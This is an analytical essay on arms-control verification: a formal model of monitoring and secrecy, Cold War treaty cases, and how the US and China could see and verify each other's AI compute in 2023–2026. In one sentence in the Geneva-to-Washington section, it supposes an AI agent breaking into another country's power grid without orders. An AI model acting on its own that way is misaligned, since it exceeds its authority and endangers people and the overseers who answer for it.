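| δ | What a payoff in the next period is worth now, as a fraction | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period's effort produces the weapon | 0.3 |
| k | Cost of one period's effort | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded | varies |
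| M | What the monitor gets from conflict before the weapon exists | 5 |
| P | What the arming state gets from the same conflict | 3 |
| N | What the arming state gets once it has the weapon | 7 |
| S | What the two states together save by avoiding conflict | 2 |

If the thing the two states divide is worth 1 in every period, its total value is 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ = 0.9. Conflict would leave them with 5 and 3, or 8 in total, so avoiding it saves 2.

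Without an agreement, the arming state tries to build the weapon, and in this illustration the result is conflict. The monitor can get 5 by acting at once, and the arming state can expect about 4.84 from arming in peace. They would need a total of 9.84 to stay at peace, but the expected cost of arming leaves only about 9.73 to share. With other numbers, the monitor might tolerate the arming, and M and P would then be what each state gets from peace after the cost of arming.

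The arming state keeps inspectors out even though both states know it is arming. Coe and Vaynman explain in their online appendix that it does so only to avoid giving the monitor an advantage in conflict. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to keep its airfields unmapped in 1955, when the Americans already knew it was building bombers.

### A deal without inspectors

In a closed deal, which the monitor checks only by its own means, the arming state promises not to build the weapon and the monitor rewards it with a better division. The deal can last if

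δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from having the weapon minus the cost of trying to build it. The left side is the expected loss. The monitor can offer a reward of at most S, the whole saving. The arming state loses this reward if its effort succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if its effort fails and the monitor detects it.

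With the illustrative numbers, the temptation to cheat is 0.98. If the monitor has a 0.2 chance of detecting an arming effort, the expected loss from cheating is 0.79, so the arming state will cheat. If the chance is 0.5, the expected loss is 1.17 and the deal holds. The expected loss equals the temptation when the chance of detection, τ, is about 0.35. Coe and Vaynman call the need to reach this minimum the transparency requirement.

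The minimum is higher for weapons that a state can build quickly or that would greatly change the balance of power. It is also higher for more skilled states, because a country with experienced nuclear engineers is more likely to finish a secret bomb before anyone notices.

### What inspectors add and what they learn

Suppose the monitor starts with a τ of 0.2, which is too low for a closed deal, but the arming state can raise it by admitting inspectors. If the inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, any τ above about 0.35 would support an agreement. Coe and Vaynman show that without collateral information, some level of inspection would always be enough, however decisive the weapon or strong the temptation. The monitor would be no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both states would save the cost of the race.

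Now suppose that inspections do reveal useful secrets, so that greater openness raises M and lowers P. An open deal has to meet the same condition as a closed one, with the new values of M and P. It also has to meet a security requirement:

M + λN + (1 − λ)P₀ − k/δ ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here P₀, still 3, is what the arming state would get from conflict if it had kept inspectors out. The monitor will not accept less than M, because it could get that much from a conflict by using what it has learned. The arming state can expel the inspectors and start arming, which is worth λN + (1 − λ)P₀ − k/δ, or about 4.09. If these two amounts add up to more than 10, no division will satisfy both states.

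In the mild case, each unit of τ moves 1 point of conflict value from the inspected state to the monitor. Raising τ from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore moves 0.2 points, giving the monitor 5.2 and the inspected state 2.8. The sum of 5.2 and 4.09 is 9.29, which easily meets the security requirement. The lowest τ that deters cheating rises slightly, from 0.35 to 0.39, because the monitor must keep more for itself and so has less to offer as a reward.

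In the severe case, each unit of τ moves 10 points, so raising τ to 0.35 moves 1.5 points and gives the monitor 6.5. Adding 4.09 makes 10.59, so the deal fails. The inspected state would be safe only up to a τ of about 0.29. Even within that limit it would cheat, because more openness reduces the reward for complying faster than it raises the risk of being caught.

| Points moved per unit of τ | Lowest τ that deters cheating | Highest τ that is safe | Can an open deal work? |
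|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.39 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.66 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.50 | No |
| 10 | None | 0.29 | No |

With these numbers, open deals become impossible at about 2.65 points per unit. Beyond that point, better inspectors would not help, but it would help if inspectors learned less about things they were not sent to check.

The model leaves out some of what made the historical disputes difficult. In the model, monitoring can miss a violation but never produces a false alarm. In practice, the American government accused the Soviet Union of toxin attacks in Southeast Asia that nobody could substantiate. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest risk of false alarms would not change their results, but a high one would make deals harder to sustain. Both states in the model also know everything, including how well monitoring works, except whether the other is currently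 arming. In 1959, however, American and Soviet scientists could not agree on how well seismographs detected nuclear tests.

### Why a closed state has more to lose

A closed society makes the trade-off worse in two ways. Its rival can learn less about it without its cooperation, and so needs more inspection. Each inspection also reveals more, because the government has published less. Coe and Vaynman compare a country with a free press, where civilian companies own the relevant sites, to one where the government controls the press and the army runs the sites. Inspectors in the second country may discover the quality of other weapons, the state of the economy, corruption, or discontent among officers.

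An equal inspection rule is unattractive to a closed state that can already observe its rival fairly well. Suppose, again with invented figures, that without inspectors the United States has a 0.2 chance of detecting a Soviet violation, while Soviet attachés and analysts have a 0.5 chance of detecting an American one. By the earlier calculation, Moscow can do without inspectors but Washington cannot. Mutual inspection would therefore expose Soviet secrets in return for evidence Moscow hardly needs. In the version of the model where both states arm and monitor, they cannot reach an agreement based on mutual inspection if this trade-off is too severe for either one.

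A top-secret paper written for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963 described the Soviet position in much the same way, concluding that Moscow mainly feared inspectors would find new targets for an American attack on Soviet forces. The paper also mentioned that Soviet leaders objected to any authority on their territory that they did not control. The model does not account for this second objection, which would remain even if inspectors learned nothing of military value.

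The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, under which inspectors would see polar stations rather than bomber bases. Coe and Vaynman reasonably take this as evidence that Moscow did not oppose inspection in principle.

Open societies can face a severe trade-off too. The CIA's 1951 study of an arms census warned that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspection because stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and Britain was safe only while other countries did not know it. If France had learned of the shortage, it might also have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Khrushchev would later hide a similar weakness in his missile force. Yet the same governments limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to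 build and was very hard to hide.

Secrets may also be in the same place as the thing that inspectors need to see. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the office that concealed Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors who searched the palaces properly would have learned how to reach him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq obstructed many of the inspectors' visits, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996.

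Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could reduce the problem by telling the monitor only whether the inspected state was complying. But both states would have to trust the third party, and Iraq had good reason to distrust UN inspectors. The CIA had penetrated their teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup.

### The freeze and SALT I

Coe and Vaynman compare pairs of similar Cold War negotiations that had different results. Johnson's proposed missile freeze of 1964, which required inspectors, failed, but SALT I succeeded in 1972 without requiring them. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites had by then improved the United States' chance of detecting violations enough to make an agreement without inspectors possible.

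The theory's best evidence that inspection was a problem for both sides comes from American officials. In 1964, they privately worried that inspections to check a ban on new re-entry vehicles would reveal the characteristics of American warheads. One of them later said that mutual inspection of weapons stocks had been no more acceptable to Washington than to Moscow. The shift from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which satellites could count, also fits the theory well.

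The timing fits less well. The appendix misdates SALT I to 1979, the year of SALT II, and says the launch of American spy satellites made the difference between the 1964 freeze proposal and SALT I. But Corona satellites had been returning film for more than three years before the freeze proposal. After 1964, satellites improved and officials became willing to rely on them alone.

The freeze would also have locked in Soviet inferiority, as the appendix acknowledges in a footnote, whereas SALT I did not. In the model, the monitor could have persuaded a weaker state to accept inferiority by giving it something else it wanted. The freeze offered Moscow nothing in return, so Moscow might well have refused it even without a demand for inspectors.

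### The two rounds of INF talks

The talks on intermediate-range missiles failed in 1983 and succeeded in 1987. Satellites could not reliably track mobile launchers in either year, so an agreement needed inspectors both times. Coe and Vaynman therefore look for a change in what inspectors would reveal.

The change on the American side was partly technical. After the first talks broke down in late 1983, the Defense Department asked Sandia National Laboratories, which develops nuclear weapons technology, for ways to monitor the exits of a missile factory. Sandia was working on specific designs by 1986 and built a full-scale demonstration site. Meanwhile, critics in Washington called unlimited inspection the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

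Soviet leaders changed their minds about what they were protecting. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation on European security, argued that inspections would also give Moscow useful information about American forces. Marshal Akhromeyev objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians overruled him and sent him to discuss inspections with the Americans.

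By 1987 the Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov was complaining that the Americans wanted inspectors only at factory gates, while his side would let them inside. Some of these Soviet offers were probably bluffs, as Coe and Vaynman concede, but internal Soviet papers show that officials were preparing inspection proposals before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. It is hard to measure a trade-off separately from the decision it is supposed to explain. Arguing that inspections must have become safe because Moscow accepted them is circular. The Politburo debate and the work at Sandia help avoid this problem because both came before the treaty.

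Other causes may also have contributed to the INF treaty. Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds, and American Pershing missiles had arrived in Europe. In the model, the Pershings would make the lack of a deal worse for Moscow, and so increase the benefit of making one. The INF case shows that safer inspection methods helped, but not that the treaty would have been impossible without them.

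### Opponents at home

In the SIPRI study, Krass puts more weight on domestic politics than on information. The American political scientist Nancy Gallagher similarly argues in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that the amount of verification an agreement needs depends on political beliefs that no technical analysis can settle. In the first decade of the Cold War, some insisted on "foolproof" verification. In the 1960s, scholars around Harvard and MIT considered verification "adequate" if it revealed militarily significant violations in time to respond. Reagan's officials demanded "effective" verification, a much stricter standard, because they thought even small violations could give Moscow an advantage.

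In the model, these groups disagree about the lowest acceptable τ. Coe and Vaynman reply that this disagreement would not matter if inspection revealed no other secrets, because both governments could adopt whatever τ satisfied the most suspicious senator. The Limited Test Ban Treaty partly supports their argument. The Senate readily approved this ban, which needed no inspectors, when a full ban with seven inspections a year lacked the votes.

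Their reply works only for opponents who would accept some treaty. Gallagher describes Richard Perle and Caspar Weinberger, two senior Pentagon officials under Reagan, as wanting arms talks only for public relations. In 1999, some Republican senators opposed a treaty banning all nuclear tests because a Democratic president had negotiated it, and others because they wanted the United States to remain free to test. More inspections would not have changed their votes. In 2010, twice as many Republican senators voted against New START as for it, although the treaty restored inspections that had lapsed the year before.

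Coe and Vaynman's model treats each state as a single decision-maker, but their own account of 1986 also depends on domestic politics. Soviet generals and politicians had different secrets to protect, and Moscow accepted inspectors when the people whom inspections would embarrass lost the internal argument.

### Negotiating for advantage

Governments also use negotiations to gain an advantage. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage. He finds that policymakers often pursue several at once. In a later study, he advised the American government on how to pursue advantage. *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*, a summary by NPEC, the research group that published the study, says his first rule is not to limit technologies in which the United States has a decisive lead.

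In *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), James Cameron finds the same approach in the START negotiations of the 1980s. The United States concentrated on land-based missiles, which in 1980 carried about 75 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads but only 24 per cent of American ones. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure." Gorbachev later agreed to cut the force of heavy SS-18 missiles from 308 to 154.

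The dispute over cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines is a useful test of the two explanations. American negotiators refused to limit these missiles, saying that nobody could tell a nuclear one from a conventional one. Soviet negotiators answered that this problem would disappear if the treaty banned all such missiles with a range over 600 kilometres. They later offered to allow the missiles only on certain submarines and to count each of those submarines as fully loaded. The Americans rejected both proposals because they planned to put conventional cruise missiles on about 190 ships and submarines. In the end, each government promised to deploy no more than 880 nuclear ones, with no verification.

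American officials also cited verification when they tried to ban mobile land-based missiles. They privately admitted that the United States could not effectively target such missiles, which was why the Soviet Union wanted them. In both cases verification was a real difficulty, but the United States used it to support a position it preferred for other reasons.

Coe and Vaynman answer Maurer and an earlier book by Cameron by arguing that a state that wants superiority should still prefer to get it through an agreement, which is cheaper than an arms race. That is true if both sides agree on how the race would end. But if, in the illustration above, the monitor expects to get 7 of the 10 points from a race and the other state expects 4, no division will satisfy both, even with perfect and harmless inspection. American officials confident in their technology and Soviet officials confident in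 their heavy missiles could have been in this position.

But Bush and Gorbachev did sign START, which required extensive inspections. Cameron's evidence therefore better explains which weapons a treaty limits than why treaties are rare.

### Proposals made for an audience

Some proposals were not meant to produce an agreement. In April 1982 Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Reagan that he needed a dramatic arms control proposal to "reverse the momentum of the peace movement". Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse. In 1984, during preparations for a chemical weapons treaty, the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted to offer unimpeded inspection of every government-owned site. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected that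 the United States should not propose what it could not accept.

Inspection offers made as propaganda fit the theory. A government can safely make an insincere offer only if the other government is very likely to refuse, and Soviet secrecy made refusal likely. But insincerity weakens the historical evidence, because a record of American offers and Soviet refusals may mainly show what each government wanted voters and allies to believe. Internal papers are more reliable, but far more American than Soviet ones are available.

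### Technology with civilian uses

Between the wars, governments could not agree to limit military aircraft, partly because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the prospects for an agreement depend on how a technology's uses affect the information that the agreement requires and reveals, not simply on whether the technology has both civilian and military uses.

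They look at how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how far the technology is integrated into other activities. As *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises their argument, monitoring requires more transparency when the uses are harder to tell apart, and inspection exposes more security secrets when the technology is more integrated. In the earlier model, poor distinguishability lowers the monitor's starting τ, and greater integration increases the number of points that each unit of τ transfers.

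Missile silos are easy to distinguish from civilian facilities, but a biological weapons plant can look like a vaccine plant. Technology can make two military products easier to tell apart. At Votkinsk, an X-ray system helped inspectors distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 without revealing much of the SS-25's design.

Negotiators can sometimes choose to monitor an activity that is easier to inspect. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow to produce material for a bomb. But engineers can turn that material into a weapon quickly at a military base and pass off the work as conventional explosives testing. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran therefore gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants, but Coe and Vaynman note that it did not provide for monitoring the military bases where explosives testing had reportedly taken place. They defend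 this gap, arguing that easy access to the bases could have given the United States targets for an attack.

Banning both civilian and military uses of a technology would remove the need to distinguish them. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers could in principle have banned all motor vehicles to limit mechanised armies, but the economic cost would have been absurd. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on competition to build superintelligent AI, concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that controls on developing superintelligence have better prospects.

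## What the United States and China can see of each other's compute, 2023–2026

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the chance of an agreement depends partly on what each side can see without the other's help. For compute, what each side can see varies by item, and only some items fit the Cold War pattern of an open America facing a closed rival. The table roughly compares what an outsider can learn from public sources.

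| Item | American developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre sites and power | Mostly visible | Partly visible |
| Number of chips | Estimates | Estimates that differ more widely |
| Ownership | Usually traceable | Often traceable, but harder since 2023 |
| Size of training runs | Mostly undisclosed | Several developers publish it |
| Model weights | Mostly private | Several developers publish them |
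| Training methods | Mostly private | Several developers describe them in detail |

### Buildings and power

A large American data centre is hard to build in secret. The developer needs local approval, a connection to the grid and, if it burns gas on site, an air-pollution permit. These applications usually produce public documents. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI applied for a permit to run 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, then published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines at the site. It could check the company's figure without a treaty or xAI's permission.

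Epoch AI, an American research organisation, studies data centres using permits, company statements and satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so Epoch's researchers count and measure the cooling fans outside the building to estimate how much power it can draw. They began publishing the results in November 2025, starting with the largest American sites. They estimated that these sites held about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

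Power is only a rough guide to compute, partly because the fans on a site's roof may look the same whether its chips are old or new. Suppose, using rounded figures, that a site can draw 100 megawatts. With older chips that need 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, it could run about 71,000. With newer chips that need 2.1 kilowatts each but work 2.5 times as fast, it could run about 48,000, equivalent to about 119,000 of the older ones.

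Commercial satellites photograph China too, and data-centre cooling fans look much the same there as in the United States. Outsiders have more trouble learning which buildings to examine and what is inside them. Chinese local governments and companies publish some of this information in investment approvals and invitations to tender. In July 2025 Bloomberg News used such documents to identify about three dozen planned data centres, mostly in the western deserts. Their developers wanted to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that Washington barred from export to China. Former American officials told Bloomberg they believed China had only about 25,000 such chips. The documents did not show how many chips had arrived at the sites.

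Beijing also publishes plans and totals. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme of 2022 named eight regional hubs for data centres. In mid-2025 the industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 exaflops, or 788 billion billion operations per second, which is roughly the peak speed of 800,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The ministry gave no list of sites that outsiders could use to check the figure. In SALT II the Soviet Union likewise declared totals without locations, but American satellites had already counted most of the launchers.

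### Chips and their owners

For several years, the easiest way to count the chips Chinese companies had was to look at the sales of the American company Nvidia. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought about 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent about 230,000 each. Nvidia knew its direct customers, and the US government could require licences for the more powerful chips.

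This source becomes less useful as Chinese companies turn to domestic chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output that year at about 800,000. Kessler and SemiAnalysis may have counted different things, since Huawei had stockpiled parts made in Taiwan, but a fourfold difference is too large for a treaty baseline. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could buy under licence, because they were building up their own chip industry. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes him as saying that China was "probably many years behind".

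Data centre ownership is easier to trace in the United States, where listed companies have to report large investments to shareholders, but developers often start projects under another name. Meta's data centre in Louisiana, for example, first appeared in public records under the name Laidley LLC. Researchers can trace Chinese owners through business registries, but in 2023 several Chinese data providers restricted foreign access to corporate and academic databases.

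Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad, so a count of chips in China misses some of the compute available to Chinese developers. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

### What the datasets miss

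In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025) assembled one of the broadest public datasets of these systems, covering about 500 from 2019 to 2025. They found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15 per cent. But they estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. In the public version, they also withheld the names of Chinese systems and rounded their figures, so readers cannot match Chinese entries to buildings, although they often can for American ones.

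The shares are reliable only if the dataset covers both countries equally well. If it includes 15 per cent of the computing power both in China and elsewhere, China's true share is the 15 per cent that the dataset shows. If coverage elsewhere stays at 15 per cent but the dataset includes only 10 per cent of China's computing power, China's true share is about 21 per cent. If it includes only 5 per cent, the true share is about 35 per cent. The dataset could also overstate China's share, because Chinese local governments like to advertise their computing centres. With 30 per cent coverage of China, the true share would be about 8 per cent.

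Epoch AI has since added estimates of chip sales, based on manufacturers' revenues and analysts' reports. The estimates include chips in data centres that nobody has identified, so they are better for estimating world totals. They are less useful for finding a particular chip, because sales figures do not show where buyers installed the chips.

### Private laboratories and published weights

The contrast reverses inside the laboratory. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI also did not release the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anthropic and Google have treated their leading models much the same way.

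In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model and a training report detailed enough for a rough check of the compute used. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the main run needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this run on Nvidia H800s, which implies that each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly a third of its peak speed at standard 16-bit precision. That is plausible, so the published figures are at least consistent with one another.

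DeepSeek's published figures do not show how much compute it had. The company said it used 2,048 chips to train V3 and left earlier experiments out of its cost estimate. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation. If so, the most transparent report from a leading Chinese developer covered about 4 per cent of them, and an agreement limiting compute would have to cover the rest too.

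Both sides have exceptions. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024 and reported that it had used up to 16,000 H100 chips and 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version. OpenAI released two smaller models with open weights in August 2025. Alibaba, which had published many of its models, kept its largest one private in September 2025. Companies usually decide whether to publish for commercial reasons, so a Chinese developer that publishes to gain users may stop once it has them.

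Anyone with access to a model can study its answers, even if its weights are private. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* reports that Washington has accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the answers. Outsiders can also compare models on tests. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Two weeks earlier, President Trump had claimed that the United States led by at least a year. The two figures use different measures, and neither shows how much compute a country has.

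### What governments know

A government can learn things about its own companies that the public cannot. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered American companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and about very large computing clusters. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. China requires developers to register generative AI services offered to the public with its internet regulator, which can ask for information that foreigners never see.

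Neither arrangement gives a government a complete list of its country's chips. In a 2024 report for the Department of Energy, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated how much electricity American data centres used. It worked largely from equipment shipments because no national register of meter readings existed.

Most of what each government knows about the other's compute is secret. American officials have licence applications, satellites and intelligence reports. Chinese officials have spies as well as access to American permits and company filings. Kessler presumably had classified evidence for his estimate of Huawei's production, but outsiders could not examine it. The gap between what the two governments know may therefore be smaller or larger than the gap in public information.

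### From Geneva to Washington

Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI. Their diplomats and technology officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's technology. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office, but in November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

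At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials argued that the talks would also give Washington useful insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In 1957, Dulles had wanted similar insight from a first agreement with Moscow. Chinese officials can also read the former officials' argument, which gives them a reason to disclose less in the talks.

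Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the next official exchange in New York in September 2026. According to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, China's commerce ministry described it as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade talks. Officials who were also negotiating tariffs had taken over the subject from the diplomats and technology specialists who handled it in Geneva.

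Xi then visited Washington, and both governments published the results on 26 September, Chinese time. The White House text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits. It included commitments to hold another exchange by November and to create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry made the same commitments but called the subject AI rather than SI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

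The main difference was over the name. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a more careful Chinese statement, in which Beijing said it "respects the US side's wording". The disagreement could matter later because a treaty on "super intelligence" might cover only future systems, while one on AI could cover almost any data centre. Trump, however, uses the two terms to mean the same thing.

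Neither text defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. A channel might still help if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid without orders from any government. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, said neither government had a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. But a warning about such an intrusion requires a government to disclose only the incident, not its chips or data centres.

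Trump made clear that he did not want to disclose much more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He added that China wanted to stop American progress. The president of the more open country was now reluctant to open up because he believed his country was ahead, whereas in 1955 the leader of the weaker and more closed country had refused.

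### Shenzhen and after

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel was not yet operating. The American government broadcaster VOA cited a Reuters report that communication still depended mainly on direct contact between senior officials.

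Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. In the Chinese account that Global Times reprints, Xi called for more communication on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent was more specific the next day, saying that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (quoted in Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

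The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the start of a large operation. VOA reported that no written statement after the meeting contained either version, and TechRadar adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A human's part in a military decision would also be much harder to observe than a data centre.

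Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails". During the same trip he rejected any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. He may see no contradiction, since two governments can agree on rules without a global body, but he described no rule that would limit what an American company could build.

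Newspapers disagreed about which meeting the September text promised for November. The Korea Times took it to be the Shenzhen summit itself. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the two governments had confirmed a separate dialogue for 27 November and were preparing its agenda and list of participants. As of December 2026, there is no confirmation that this dialogue took place or that the incident channel has opened. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

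Neither government has publicly put mutual compute limits or data-centre inspections on the agenda of these talks. Compute comes up in their disputes as something that Washington restricts and Beijing wants. Four days before the summit, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including joint efforts against theft and smuggling. VOA paraphrased a Chinese spokeswoman as objecting to "closed, exclusive groupings". On 1 December China's commerce ministry said that the new American rules on remote access to computing power were meant to suppress Chinese AI, according to HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白*.

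### Unofficial talks

Scholars, retired officials and company researchers from both countries discuss more in unofficial meetings, which diplomats call Track Two, than their governments do. What they say there commits no government. At one such meeting, in Venice in September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for research on how states could verify one another's claims about AI safety. The official texts of 2026 contain nothing comparable.

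Unofficial talks can still prepare official ones. Sarah Beran, a former White House official, told KPBS that the Biden administration used them to float ideas for resuming military contacts with China, then negotiated through formal channels. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said years of such discussions made the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons possible. He took part in talks on military AI, so he may overrate their influence. Some participants complained that the Trump administration took less interest in these dialogues than its predecessors.

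Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, proposed at a public discussion there in October 2026 that the two governments begin with "selective sharing". They could discuss limited information about incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating what each must disclose. This would avoid an early dispute over secrets, but it would reveal little about either country's chips. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, also thought arms control was the wrong framework for now. He told the Brookings audience that the two countries saw the risks differently and that negotiators lacked the data they would need.

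## What the Cold War record suggests for a compute agreement

If negotiators lack data, as Lewis said, they could start by agreeing to exchange some. Neither government has proposed this, but researchers have studied how each could check the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers agreements that a well-resourced government might try to break. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, covers rules on any activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Their methods can be applied to three commitments, each of which needs more cooperation than the one before: declarations of large data centres, caps on the number of chips, and limits on training runs.

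### Declaring large data centres

Each government would list its data centres above an agreed size, with their locations, owners and power supply. Permits, tenders and satellite images already reveal many of these sites, so each side could check much of the other's list without sending inspectors. Satellite images can confirm that a declared building exists or reveal a large undeclared one that needs explaining, but they cannot prove that no sites are missing from the list. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists the difficulty of proving such negative claims among the main challenges for AI agreements. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

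Outsiders need the host's help to learn what is inside a building and who uses it. Nuclear inspectors have long worked from the host's declarations. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), states that have renounced nuclear weapons declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors regularly measure what is there.

An honest Chinese list might reveal which companies have chips that American law bars them from buying. Either side's list might reveal military customers, and it could also serve as a target list, as a list of airfields would have done in 1955. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a proposed form of deterrence in which states sabotage a rival that is close to dominating AI. Satellites have already found many of the largest sites, so a list would add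 little about their locations. Inspectors would learn more by seeing the sites' power, cooling and security from the inside.

### Capping the number of chips

A compute cap requires a count of all the chips in a country and an agreed way to compare old chips with new ones. Outsiders can estimate the count from sales and factory output. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). This gives outsiders an advantage that Cold War analysts lacked, because the superpowers built their missiles in their own factories. The advantage shrinks as China moves to domestic chips.

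According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors with access to data centres could start counting chips immediately and install cameras to confirm that declared chips stay there. Later, chips could report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. This method shows only the general area, yet it requires chips that are very secure against tampering.

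Inspectors could also count the chips leaving a factory without watching production, as Americans did with missiles at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk. But China might want to keep the count secret, because it would show how far export controls had held its chip industry back. Monitoring features could be built into the chips, but neither government would trust the other's chips without comparing the hardware with its design, and chip designs are valuable commercial secrets.

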